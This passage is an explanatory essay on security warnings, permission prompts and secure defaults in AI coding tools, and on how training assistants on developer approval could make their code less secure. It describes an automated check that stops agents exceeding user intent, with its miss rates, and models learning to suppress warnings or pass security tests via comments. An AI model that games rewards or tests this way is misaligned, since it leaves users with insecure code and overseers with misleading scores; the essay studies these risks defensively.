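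Where the explanation appeared also seems to have mattered. Chrome described the specific error in the main text, and click-through rates ranged from 57.4% for an expired certificate to 81.8% for one from an untrusted issuer. Firefox put the details behind a link that nobody in the sample opened, and the type of error made little difference to what its users did. A coding tool should therefore give its reason in the warning itself.

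Seeing a warning repeatedly can make people pay less attention to it, an effect called habituation. The untrusted-issuer error accounted for 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users clicked through it more often and faster than the others. About half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. These differences are consistent with habituation but don't prove it, since people may see some errors mainly on sites they already trust.

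Time away from a warning seems to reduce habituation to it. *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) cites a field study of Chrome by Weinberger and Felt and a brain-imaging study by Vance and colleagues, both of which concluded that the risk of habituation falls after a week. A coding agent that asks for permission every few minutes doesn't give developers that break.

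Despite their technical skill, developers may be no more likely than other people to heed warnings. In Firefox, Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 18.2% of malware warnings and 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 7.1% and 8.9% for Windows users. Chrome's malware warning showed the opposite pattern, so the evidence is mixed.

### Warnings written for developers

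Gorski and colleagues tested a developer warning under favourable conditions. They modified PyCrypto, a Python library for encryption, so that it printed a message when a program used a weak method. The message identified the line of code and included an explanation of the risk, secure replacement code and instructions for turning the warning off.

In the experiment, 53 participants each worked on two encryption tasks with either the ordinary library or the modified one. In the group with the modified library, 11 solutions triggered the warning, and developers made 8 of them (73%) secure. In the other group, 22 solutions would have triggered it, and developers made only one of those secure. The warning did not measurably change how easy developers found the library to use.

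With only eleven cases, the true rate of repair could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The warning also appeared for only half of the insecure solutions in the warning group, because the library did not check for every mistake. The developers were seeing the warning for the first time, in a test designed to produce no false alarms. The researchers left habituation to later work, so the result shows how well a good warning can work before people get used to it.

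Developers disagree about how they want to receive warnings. For *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Danilova, Naiakshina and Smith (2020) interviewed 14 professional developers and 12 students, held a focus group with seven researchers, and surveyed another 50 professionals. No single type of warning was the favourite. Most people in the interviews and focus group disliked pop-ups because they interrupted work, although some less experienced participants thought them useful for very important problems. The most popular time for a warning was just before committing, which means recording a finished change in version control. Most people wanted one warning while programming and another just before committing.

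They also disagreed about whether developers should be able to ignore warnings. Most wanted that option, because tools make mistakes and some code is only for testing. Others wanted the tool to refuse a commit until the developer had fixed the problem. These are stated preferences, and developers may not act on the warnings they like. Several people who were used to yellow markers beside the code said they tended to ignore them.

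False alarms make developers even less tolerant of warnings. Danilova and colleagues cite a survey of 375 Microsoft developers, from which Christakis and Bird concluded that false positives should stay below 15–20%. They also cite interviews in which Johnson and colleagues found that developers had stopped using static analysers because of false alarms, poor presentation and too many warnings.

A developer can also read a warning and still misjudge the code. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelancers a password-storage task in four conditions. In three of them, an assistant resembling ChatGPT suggested MD5, an outdated hash that is far too fast to protect passwords well. The researchers studied the effects of security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and official guidelines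 on password storage.

All three measures improved security awareness. But 32% of the developers notified about the insecure suggestion still accepted a weak implementation, believing it was secure, and were often confident in that choice. MD5 may be especially likely to cause this mistake because it produces a hash, so a developer who knows that passwords need hashing can assume it is secure. A useful warning would explain why MD5 is unsuitable for passwords and supply code for a better hash.

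### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Coding agents ask for decisions much more often than a library does. Claude Code's manual mode asks the developer to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% doesn't prove that users had stopped paying attention. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for changes. Still, the 39% shows that users don't approve everything, and they may find it easier to judge a plan for their project than a single shell command.

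Anthropic tested attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals are enough to fill in every combination:

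| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's success rate did not change with session length.

These figures are best treated as rough. Anthropic ran the study itself and used the results to justify changing the default in its product. The testers worked on an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Similar motives could have made Anthropic's testers less careful than developers protecting their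 own code.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also a comparison between different testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing theirs may have been quicker to approve things from the start. Habituation is a likely explanation, but a firmer test would put the dangerous command at a random position and make sure every tester reached it.

A comparison based only on dangerous commands also favours caution, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also reports results for ordinary actions. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 such actions from employees' sessions, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who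 carefully reviews every action.

The August article also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

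Many developers were already avoiding the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose program such as Python, which is nearly as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

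This evidence suggests that developers can be paying very little attention after 50 prompts in a session, and that many remove the prompts altogether. It doesn't establish a fixed number of prompts that developers will tolerate. A developer who allows every Python command to save time also gives up the chance to stop the rare dangerous one.

### A procedure for choosing

The evidence suggests choosing a response for each kind of risk separately:

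1. Estimate how much harm would follow if nobody intervened. Include harm to the application's users, since a developer's own reaction may not reflect it.
2. Work out when the harm becomes hard to undo.
3. Run the detector on ordinary work and measure what share of its alarms are wrong.
4. Choose a response from the table below.
5. Test the response with harmless planted cases, late in a session as well as early. Track how many developers turn it off.

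| Harm | Alarms usually right | Alarms often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | Silence, or a quiet marker | Silence |
| Small but hard to undo | Warning | Silence |
| Serious but still easy to undo | Warning with a fix, then a block before release | Warning before committing |
| Serious and hard to undo | Block, with a safer alternative | Question |

The boundaries are a matter of judgement. Based on the Microsoft survey, alarms that reach a developer could count as "often wrong" when more than about 20% of them are wrong.

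Whether a mistake can be undone depends on what the company is trying to protect. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the automated check because developers can review the edits through version control. That is reasonable if the concern is damage to the files. A function that stores passwords in plain text is also easy to correct while it exists only on the developer's computer, but correcting it after an attacker has copied a database of real passwords won't undo the theft. The best time to block insecure code is therefore before release, with an earlier warning so that developers can fix the problem while they still remember the code well.

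The third step needs care because a detector can make few mistakes on harmless actions and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. Anthropic's check has two stages: a fast filter, then slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. Applying Anthropic's published error rates to those 10,000 actions gives:

| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
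|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | about 9 | about 850 | 99% |
| Both stages | about 8 | about 40 | 83% |

Even the two-stage check would produce far more false alarms than the limit in the Microsoft survey allows. It is workable because most false alarms go to the agent, which can usually find another way to do the task. A company can therefore accept many more of them than if each one interrupted a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

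Adding prompts can also reduce the total protection. If a tool asks about only half of all dangerous commands, and prompts are rare enough that developers stop 17% of those, it prevents 8.5% of dangerous commands. If it asked about every command and developers paid less attention, they might stop only 5% of the dangerous ones. The 17% and 5% rates come from Anthropic's test and may not apply elsewhere, but the same trade-off arises whenever extra prompts make people less attentive.

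Asking the developer is worthwhile when a decision depends on information only they have. If a developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches", for example, only the developer knows whether that includes the copies on the shared server. When the tool already has enough information to decide, asking just passes the decision to someone who will probably say yes. Where possible, the agent should group decisions that need the developer's input into one plan, since users seem more willing to challenge plans than single commands.

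The procedure leads to different responses for two password flaws. If an analyser can reliably detect a password being stored unhashed in a database, the tool should immediately offer a hashed version and block the release if the flaw remains. MD5 is harder to handle because programs also use it for harmless jobs such as finding duplicate files, so a warning about every use would often be wrong. Restricting the detector to code that handles passwords would make its warnings more reliable, and the tool would not have to ask developers about each use.

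Developers also need a way to override blocks, as many of the people interviewed by Danilova and colleagues said. Someone building a test project, for example, may have a good reason to do so. The override should require a deliberate step, apply only to that case and expire before the code reaches real users.

### Why training on approval teaches an assistant to warn less

So far, the company has decided when to interrupt developers. If the model writes the warnings instead, and the company trains it on developers' approval, training will change how often it warns.

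Suppose the assistant's code has a real flaw, and the reward is 1 when a developer keeps the code unchanged and 0 otherwise. Without a warning, developers keep it 80% of the time, so the average reward is 0.80. With a warning, 30% of developers take the advice and rewrite the code, which gives a reward of 0. The other 70% ignore the warning, but the interruption irritates some of them, and they keep the code only 75% of the time. The average reward falls to 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525.

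The warning loses reward mainly because developers follow it. If 60% did, the average reward would fall to 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. Under the earlier formula with β = 0.1, a model that initially warned half the time would end up warning about 6% of the time.

A better reward would give the assistant credit for the corrected code. If developers who take the advice keep the corrected version 80% of the time, the average reward with a warning rises to 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.525 = 0.765. That is still 0.035 below the average reward for staying silent, and after training the model would give a warning about 41% of the time. The remaining loss comes from developers who found the warning a nuisance, and it corresponds to the friction term *c* in the earlier calculation.

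Developers who are grateful for a warning could reverse this. If those who took the advice kept the corrected code 95% of the time, the average would be 0.81 and training would slightly favour warning. But the result depends on how many developers are grateful and how many are annoyed. The calculation also leaves out the breach the warning prevented.

Approvals of permission prompts would be a poor reward for similar reasons. Anthropic's users approved 97% of all prompts, and its testers approved about 95% of dangerous ones late in a session. The comparison is rough because these were different groups, but it suggests that tired developers approve dangerous commands almost as often as harmless ones. A model could also learn that asking rarely changes the answer and only delays the work. Neither of Anthropic's articles describes using approvals as a reward, so this is a prediction about the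 method, not a finding about Claude. A reward can also make a model ask too often. Composer learned to ask too many questions because asking was never penalised.

Training the assistant can't remove warnings from a separate program, such as a static analyser, so these warnings avoid part of the problem. They can also improve the feedback by helping developers notice flaws. In the earlier calculation, feedback favoured the hashed function once developers noticed plain-text storage in more than one case in five, and an analyser's warning could help them notice it that often.

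This works only for flaws the analyser recognises, and only if the warning appears before the product records the developer's reaction. Developers tend to prefer warnings just before they commit, which may be hours after they accepted the code. A warning at that point can still keep the flaw out of the finished program, but it improves the feedback only if the company also trains on what happens at the commit.

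## Making the secure version the default

A developer has to act on a warning, but a secure default applies unless the developer changes it. It therefore protects even developers who never think about security.

Secure defaults also work well when assistants are trained on which suggestions developers accept. By the earlier calculation, a secure version that adds no friction earns at least as much reward as the insecure one, so the feedback doesn't train the model away from writing secure code.

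A default can be a habit of the model or a feature of the libraries and frameworks its code uses. Training on feedback can weaken a model's habits but can't change a framework. If a framework's function for creating users hashes the password, the shortest code that works is also secure, and the model would have to write extra code to store the password in plain text.

But the protection has to be automatic. In the password-storage experiments, built-in hashing didn't help the students who never thought of using it. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar finding by Finifter, Wagner and Prechelt, who compared web applications built to the same specification with different frameworks. Automatic protections improved security, but developers easily forgot the ones they had to add by hand.

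### What simpler libraries achieved

Acar and colleagues ran their own experiment on libraries that make security choices for the developer, randomly assigning 256 Python developers to one of five cryptography libraries. PyCrypto and M2Crypto leave many choices to the developer, while cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl are meant to be easy to use safely. To make the need for security clear, the researchers asked the developers to imagine writing an app for people who collect sensitive information in dangerous places.

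Of the 256 developers, 149 worked on symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The table shows the number of mistakes they made when encrypting text. The mode is how an algorithm handles text longer than one block. A random starting value keeps identical texts from producing identical results.

| Library | Developers | Weak algorithm | Weak mode | Fixed starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
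| PyCrypto | 41 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| M2Crypto | 20 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the symmetric tasks, which also included creating and storing a key, the odds that working code was secure were about 25 times as high with Keyczar as with PyCrypto, 19 times as high with cryptography.io, and 11 times as high with PyNaCl. These estimates are imprecise (the range for Keyczar is 6 to 95), but all three differences were statistically significant.

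Keyczar had a simple interface, but its users produced working code for only 23 of their 91 tasks. Eighteen of those 23 solutions were secure, the highest share for any library, but that means only about one task in five ended with code that was both working and secure. Keyczar's documentation was an 11-page report with a few shortened examples, and the library had no public function for generating a key from Python.

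Mistakes also reappeared when a task needed something the simple interface didn't cover. One task required turning a password into an encryption key. PyNaCl had no function for this, so many developers improvised, often with a simple hash. The cryptography.io library has a simple layer and a low-level one, and tasks with separate public and private keys mostly needed the low-level layer. On those tasks, the library's 19-fold advantage over PyCrypto shrank to about 1.5-fold.

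Example code also affected security. Eleven PyCrypto users protected their stored key with DES, an outdated algorithm, and nine of them named blog or Stack Overflow posts that contained insecure code. Pasting code roughly tripled the odds that a solution worked, so developers had a good reason to do it. In about 20% of all working solutions, the developer believed that insecure code was secure.

An assistant trained on these developers' reactions would probably have come to favor PyCrypto over Keyczar, because code written with PyCrypto ran more often. A secure default has to work the first time to keep its advantage. An assistant can help by writing the working example that the documentation lacks, as long as it doesn't reproduce the old blog posts.

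### Putting secure examples in front of developers

Secure examples are often already available. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) found that 99.37% of the insecure encryption examples they examined on Stack Overflow had a secure counterpart on the site for the same use. They built a modified version of the site that marked insecure code, recommended secure posts, and blurred the rest of the page as a reminder when someone copied an insecure example.

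In an experiment with 27 people, most of them students, 16 used the modified site and 11 the ordinary one. Nobody told them the study was about security. The table shows the share of secure solutions for three of the five tasks.

| Task | Modified site | Ordinary site |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an encryption method | 86.7% | 81.8% |
| Create a key | 84.6% | 40.0% |
| Trust only one server's certificate | 76.9% | 33.3% |

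The improvements in the second and third rows were statistically significant, and the modified site had no measurable effect on whether people's code worked. On the other two tasks, fewer than half of the solutions from the modified site were secure. On one, every insecure solution came from code that the site had clearly marked as insecure. On the other, some people combined pieces of two recommended examples into insecure code.

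People clicked on the recommended links only 22 times. The reminder probably helped more, since people using the modified site tended to discard the insecure code they had copied. The design also ranked secure posts first in search results, which is the closest it came to a default. But the description of the experiment lists only the warnings, recommendations and reminders, so the result is better evidence for a well-timed reminder than for a default. An assistant can avoid the extra click by writing the secure example in its first answer.

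### Android's block on unencrypted traffic

Android provides a much larger test. An app can contact a server over HTTP, which lets others on the network read the traffic, or over HTTPS, which encrypts it. Since Android 9, released in 2018, the system has blocked HTTP in apps that target that version or later, unless the developer adds an exception.

Trend Micro's *Mobile Security* reports that the share of apps encrypting traffic by default rose from 0% at the beginning of 2018 to 80% by October 2019. *An Update on Android TLS Adoption*, by Google engineers Bonné and Brubaker (2019), puts the share at 90% among apps that targeted Android 9 or later. The figures count only apps that block HTTP, so an app in early 2018 could already have sent everything over HTTPS without being counted. Still, the default changed the settings of many apps in under two years.

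Google then made the change compulsory for active apps. From November 2019, every update had to target at least Android 9, although developers could still add exceptions.

Many developers opted out of the block. Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2020), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, examined free apps collected up to March 2020, of which 565,910 targeted Android 9 or later. On their figures, about 41% of those apps allowed HTTP for every site and another 5% allowed it for particular sites. The samples differ, but Google's deadline may explain part of the gap from the earlier 90%, because developers who had put off the change then had to make their apps work with the block or switch it off. *Plain Text, Plain Risks* (2026) found that 33.74% of 189,779 apps opted out.

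Developers often opted out because the block would have broken something they needed. *Plain Text, Plain Risks* found that advertising libraries' requirements were a frequent cause. Oltrogge and colleagues found 1,609 apps with settings copied from the instructions for one such library, MoPub. Those settings allowed HTTP everywhere except on example.com, a placeholder address the developers had left in. Other exceptions had no clear purpose, since 8,935 apps allowed HTTP for sites that already supported HTTPS. The exceptions exposed real data. Of 20 apps chosen because they were likely to handle sensitive information, 11 used HTTP, and all 11 sent login details over it.

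Certificate checks have a similar history. Android checks servers' certificates by default, but a developer who tests an app with a home-made certificate gets an error. Developers can remove the error by writing code that accepts any certificate, but some forget to take that code out. In 2012, Fahl and colleagues found that insecure checking code left 8% of 13,500 popular apps open to interception. Oltrogge and colleagues found such code in 5,511 of 15,000 recent apps, although Google had announced that its app store would block it.

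Android now lets developers test more safely by listing extra certificates in a debugging section of the settings, which has no effect in the published app. At least 10,085 apps used this section. Similarly, if a secure default blocks a developer's test, a coding assistant should suggest an exception that covers only the test, so the developer has no reason to turn off the protection everywhere.

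### What assistants do when the request is silent

Assistants often receive code in which someone has already switched off a secure default. In one Stack Overflow question, a developer asks why the web addresses in a file end with the stray characters `%0A`. The code also contains `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checks. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) report in *Do LLMs Consider Security?* that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all solved the stray-character problem, but none mentioned the certificate checks.

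The researchers gave the three models 300 questions that contained insecure code but didn't mention security. For half the questions, Stack Overflow users had pointed out a security problem, and the models warned about 22% to 40% of these. For the other half, nobody had, and the researchers rewrote the code to make it less familiar to the models. The models warned about only 12% to 17% of these. The models date from 2024, so a company should repeat the test on its own model instead of relying on these rates.

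Adding text to the request helped. Sajadi and colleagues took 50 questions on which no model had given a warning and tried two additions with GPT-4:

| Added to the question | Warnings on familiar code | Warnings on rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| "Address security vulnerabilities" | 19 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| The same phrase with a static analyser's findings | 24 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The comparison is biased towards the analyser because the researchers had used it to select the questions, so it had found a flaw in every case. With its findings added, GPT-4 also ignored the developer's question in 4 of the 50 answers. Those answers would rightly get poor feedback, but a model trained on that feedback could learn to avoid giving security advice as well as to avoid ignoring the question.

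### What instructions can achieve without retraining

A project can attach security instructions to every request through a rules file, which the coding tool reads automatically. *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) tested a manual version of this idea. Twelve developers used GPT-5.2 to build parts of a system for managing user accounts. They then learned to state security requirements in their prompts and built different features with the same model and settings. Two of the researchers checked all the code by hand.

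| Kind of weakness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Login, password rules and account recovery | 47 | 26 |
| Access to pages and data | 30 | 14 |
| Logs and error messages that reveal too much | 28 | 20 |
| Configuration and debugging features | 12 | 8 |
| Secrets, sensitive data and encryption | 16 | 15 |
| Sessions and browser requests | 8 | 8 |
| Resistance to overload and abuse | 13 | 15 |
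| Everything else | 8 | 5 |
| **Total** | **162** | **111** |

The number of most serious weaknesses fell from 24 to 5. After the training, nine of the twelve developers had a lower severity score, two had the same score and one had a higher score. Everyone did the trained round second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Kharma and colleagues suggest that the training helped most with requirements that a prompt can state clearly, such as who may open a page. Encryption and resistance to abuse depend more on framework settings and specialist knowledge.

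A rules file would save developers from writing the same requirements repeatedly, but the study did not test one. Part of the benefit may have come from developers thinking through each feature, which a general file can't replace.

Training on acceptance could also weaken the effect of a rules file. The model receives the security instruction with every request, but the developer may have written it months ago and forgotten it, and would then be no more likely than before to notice a missing hash. If the secure version is still longer or harder to run, the developer's feedback will penalise it, and the model may learn to give the instruction less weight. The secure version therefore has to be easy to accept even when a rules file requires it.

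### Rewriting the password suggestion

Suppose the registration function belongs to a project that uses Flask, a Python web framework. The assistant could save the new user in any of these ways:

```python
# Plain text
save_user(name, password)

# Hashed step by step
salt = os.urandom(16)
digest = hashlib.scrypt(password.encode(), salt=salt, n=2**14, r=8, p=5)
save_user(name, salt, digest)

# Hashed with a function that Flask projects already have
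save_user(name, generate_password_hash(password))
```

The last version uses Werkzeug, a library that Flask installs automatically. Its hashing function chooses the salt and the cost factor, then returns them with the hash as a single piece of text. The developer has to read only one more function call and an import than in the plain-text version. Django, another Python framework, goes further with its `create_user` function, which hashes the password and saves the user in one call.

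The assistant also has to change the login function to call `check_password_hash` instead of comparing passwords directly. If it changes only the registration function, new users won't be able to log in, and the developer will probably undo the secure code.

Some friction remains, especially in an existing project:

- **A new dependency.** A project that doesn't use Flask may not have Werkzeug, and some companies have to approve each new library. The assistant can use Python's standard library instead and put the longer code in a helper function, so that developers have to review it only once.
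- **The database column.** With Werkzeug's current default settings, the stored text is 162 characters long. A column with a limit of 80 characters is too short.
- **Existing accounts.** Old plain-text passwords will fail the new check. A script can hash them all at once, but someone has to run it and deal with old backups that still contain the passwords.
- **Slower tests.** Hashing is slow by design, so a test suite that creates thousands of users will take longer unless it uses a cheaper setting.
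- **Lost features.** The site can no longer email people their forgotten passwords, so it needs a way to reset them.

Most of this friction disappears in a new project, so a company should measure acceptance separately in new and existing projects. Otherwise, developers who reject the hashed version to avoid a data migration could teach the model to store plain text in new projects too.

### Rules that only the application's owners know

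A library can generate a salt because the same method suits almost every application, but it can't set rules that depend on the application, such as who may read a particular record, how many password attempts are suspicious or which details are too sensitive to log. In the study by Kharma and colleagues, 85 of the 111 weaknesses that remained after training were in the application's own logic or policies. Weaknesses of that kind had fallen by 23%, compared with 52% for weaknesses in the use of frameworks and outside libraries.

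Suppose a hospital lets nurses open the records of patients on their own ward and, at night, on any other ward they are covering. A framework can refuse all access until someone writes a rule, but it can't supply the rule. If the assistant writes one that is too strict, a nurse can't open a record, someone complains, and the developer loosens it. If the rule is too loose, the software appears to work, and there may be no complaints until someone misuses the access.

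Feedback therefore favours rules that are too loose, even if the secure version is just as short. To get the rule right, the assistant has to ask someone who knows how the wards work, and answering will always take that person time.

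## Measuring whether training on feedback has made a model less safe

So far, the argument that feedback could make a coding model less secure rests on a calculation and studies of developer behavior. Two tests can check it more directly. The first measures whether developers' reactions give insecure code a higher reward than secure code, and the second whether the model writes less secure code after training on those reactions.

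### Comparing reactions to matched suggestions

The first test is a full-scale version of the practice-project study proposed earlier, in which the editor randomly suggests secure or insecure code. The developers agree to take part in a study of coding assistants but learn only afterwards that it is about security, because even a brief mention of security changed what people did in the password experiments. They work in an isolated sandbox with invented user data.

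The company should log the same events as its product does and calculate the same reward from them. If the product tracks both Tab presses and whether the code is still there an hour later, comparing Tab presses alone could give the wrong answer.

The study has to be large. Suppose developers accept about 30% of suggestions and the company wants to detect a gap of two percentage points, such as 31% for insecure code and 29% for secure code. The number of suggestions it needs for each version is:

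n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The result is 7.84 × (0.214 + 0.206) ÷ 0.0004, or about 8,200 suggestions per version. Detecting a gap of one percentage point would take about 33,000 per version.

The formula assumes that every decision is independent. But if one developer accepts almost everything, 50 decisions from that person contain much less information than one decision each from 50 people. When each developer sees only one kind of version, the company has to multiply the sample by:

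1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of suggestions per developer and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With 50 suggestions each and a correlation of 0.05 (a guess), the multiplier is 3.45. The company then needs about 28,000 suggestions per version, and about 570 developers per version instead of 164.

Showing both kinds of version to every developer avoids much of this problem, because a habit of accepting everything raises both acceptance rates. But it doesn't help with differences in how developers respond to flaws. With 100 developers from the same mix as in the earlier example, where a tenth were security specialists, the company would need about 17,000 suggestions per version. With only 50, no number of suggestions would be enough, because the result would depend too heavily on how many specialists happened to take part.

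The same problem applies to the code. If everyone sees the same 20 pairs, one pair with an oddly named variable could noticeably shift the result. Several hundred pairs would give a better idea of how developers react to flaws in general.

A study may find no significant gap only because its sample was too small to detect one. With 8,200 independent decisions per version, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so a measured gap of 0.3 points would rule out a true gap of more than 2 points in either direction. But even a 2-point gap may be too large. By the earlier formula, a gap of that size in favour of insecure code lowers the secure share from 50% to 45% at β = 0.1, and to 27% at β = 0.02. Before it sees the data, the company should decide how large a gap it can tolerate.

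### Comparing the model before and after training

The second test needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The company gives each checkpoint the same programming tasks and counts how often its code both works and resists attack.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes 450 tasks that would suit this test, built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. In each task, a coding agent must write a missing function, a whole file or a larger part of a project. The instructions describe what the software should do and never mention security. Hidden tests then check whether the code works, and separate tests attack the running program.

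Code has to pass both sets of tests because a program that does nothing can't be exploited. The security tests have to attack the program, not just inspect its text. When five security experts reviewed the tests that came with many of these vulnerabilities, they found that a solution could sometimes pass by including particular comments. The team rewrote the tests and checked that vulnerable code still failed when it contained the fix as a comment.

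Even the combined score can hide a decline in security. These figures are invented:

| Share of tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Code works | 80% | 90% |
| Code works and is secure | 20% | 20% |
| Code works but is insecure | 60% | 70% |

The combined score hasn't changed, but the model now more often produces insecure code that a developer would have reason to accept. A company should therefore report all three rows.

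A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other changes in training. To isolate the effect of feedback, the company can train two copies of the same checkpoint on the same simulated tasks and add users' reactions for only one of them. It could train a third copy on the same reactions, shuffled among the suggestions. If the shuffled reactions change the model's security as much as the unshuffled ones do, the change comes from the extra training and not from what developers preferred.

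The starting checkpoint should be an old one. The earlier estimate for Composer was 1,750 versions a year. If each version lost 0.02 percentage points of security, no comparison with the previous version would show the loss, but the total would reach 35 points over the year.

The number of tasks also limits what this test can detect. If training caused 10% of tasks to change from passing to failing and 5% to change from failing to passing, 450 independent tasks would have a little under an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point decline. Detecting a 2-point decline with a similar chance would take about 2,900 tasks, assuming 15% of tasks still changed result. Wu and colleagues made three tasks from each vulnerability, so their 450 tasks provide somewhat less information than 450 independent ones. Running each task several times reduces the effect of chance but doesn't add new kinds of flaw.

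The two tests are most useful together:

| Reward in the first test | Security in the second test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for insecure code | Falls | Feedback selects against security |
| Higher for insecure code | Stays the same | Other training offsets the feedback, or the feedback has had little influence so far |
| About equal | Falls | The model has learned something that usually goes with acceptance, such as writing less code |
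| Higher for secure code | Falls | The harm comes from flaws or tasks that the first test left out |

### What security scores for current models can show

Public benchmarks test the finished models that companies release, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of training on feedback. They do show that current models often write code that works but isn't secure. The six leading agents that Wu and colleagues tested wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of tasks, and the other five did so for 16.4% to 24.7%.

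The team deliberately chose difficult vulnerabilities, so these figures don't estimate how much everyday code is insecure. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba. Its Qwen3.8-Max model was among the six and helped write the tests, though it finished in the middle of the group. The agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on a policy the instructions didn't state. Code that broke the hospital's rule about which nurses may open which records would have a flaw of this type.

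The longest comparison over time comes from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models and four rounds of testing. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives the rate in the first report as 55%. Nearly all the code was free of syntax errors. The prompts didn't ask for security, and Veracode tested the models alone, without the tools or human reviewers that a real project might have.

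Veracode has a commercial interest in the result, since its advice to readers includes using its own products, so its figures are worth checking against independent comparisons. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found that security improved with general ability across thirteen current models. However, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of the tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real Python projects. In 2025, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs in *BaxBench*.

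Kadam's finding doesn't necessarily contradict Veracode's. Kadam compared stronger and weaker models at one point in time. Veracode's average combines strong and weak models from several rounds, so the best models could have improved while the average barely moved. In the latest round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 68% of the security tasks, while six of the eleven models passed only 50% to 53%.

For the same reason, a flat average can't show whether feedback has harmed security. Suppose greater general ability raised the pass rate by six points and training on feedback lowered it by five. The average would rise by one point, as Veracode observed. The same would happen if feedback had no effect and greater ability raised the rate by only one point. To tell these cases apart, Veracode would need to know which models were trained on developers' reactions, and companies rarely publish that.

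The average also combines flaws that feedback could affect differently:

| Type of flaw | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% |
| Database injection | 83% |
| Web page that can run an attacker's script | 15% |
| Log entries that an attacker can forge | 12% |

If training made database code safer and web pages less safe, the changes could cancel out in an overall score. A company comparing checkpoints should therefore look at each type of flaw separately, especially those that developers are least likely to notice.

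### Whether reviewers merge secure changes less often

Public pull requests offer another indirect check. Reviewers either merge an agent's proposed change or close it, and a company could use that decision as a reward. If reviewers merged secure changes less often, training on merges would favor less secure code.

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and identified 1,293 that concerned security. Reviewers merged 61.5% of the security-related requests that had reached a decision, compared with 77.3% of the others. That seems to show strong resistance to security work, but most of the gap disappears when the comparison is between requests of similar size. The researchers measured size by the length of the request's description:

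| Length of description | Security-related requests merged | Other requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Reviewers merged long requests less often regardless of topic, and three-quarters of the security-related requests were long. The small differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Only the long requests show a clear gap, of 6.8 points.

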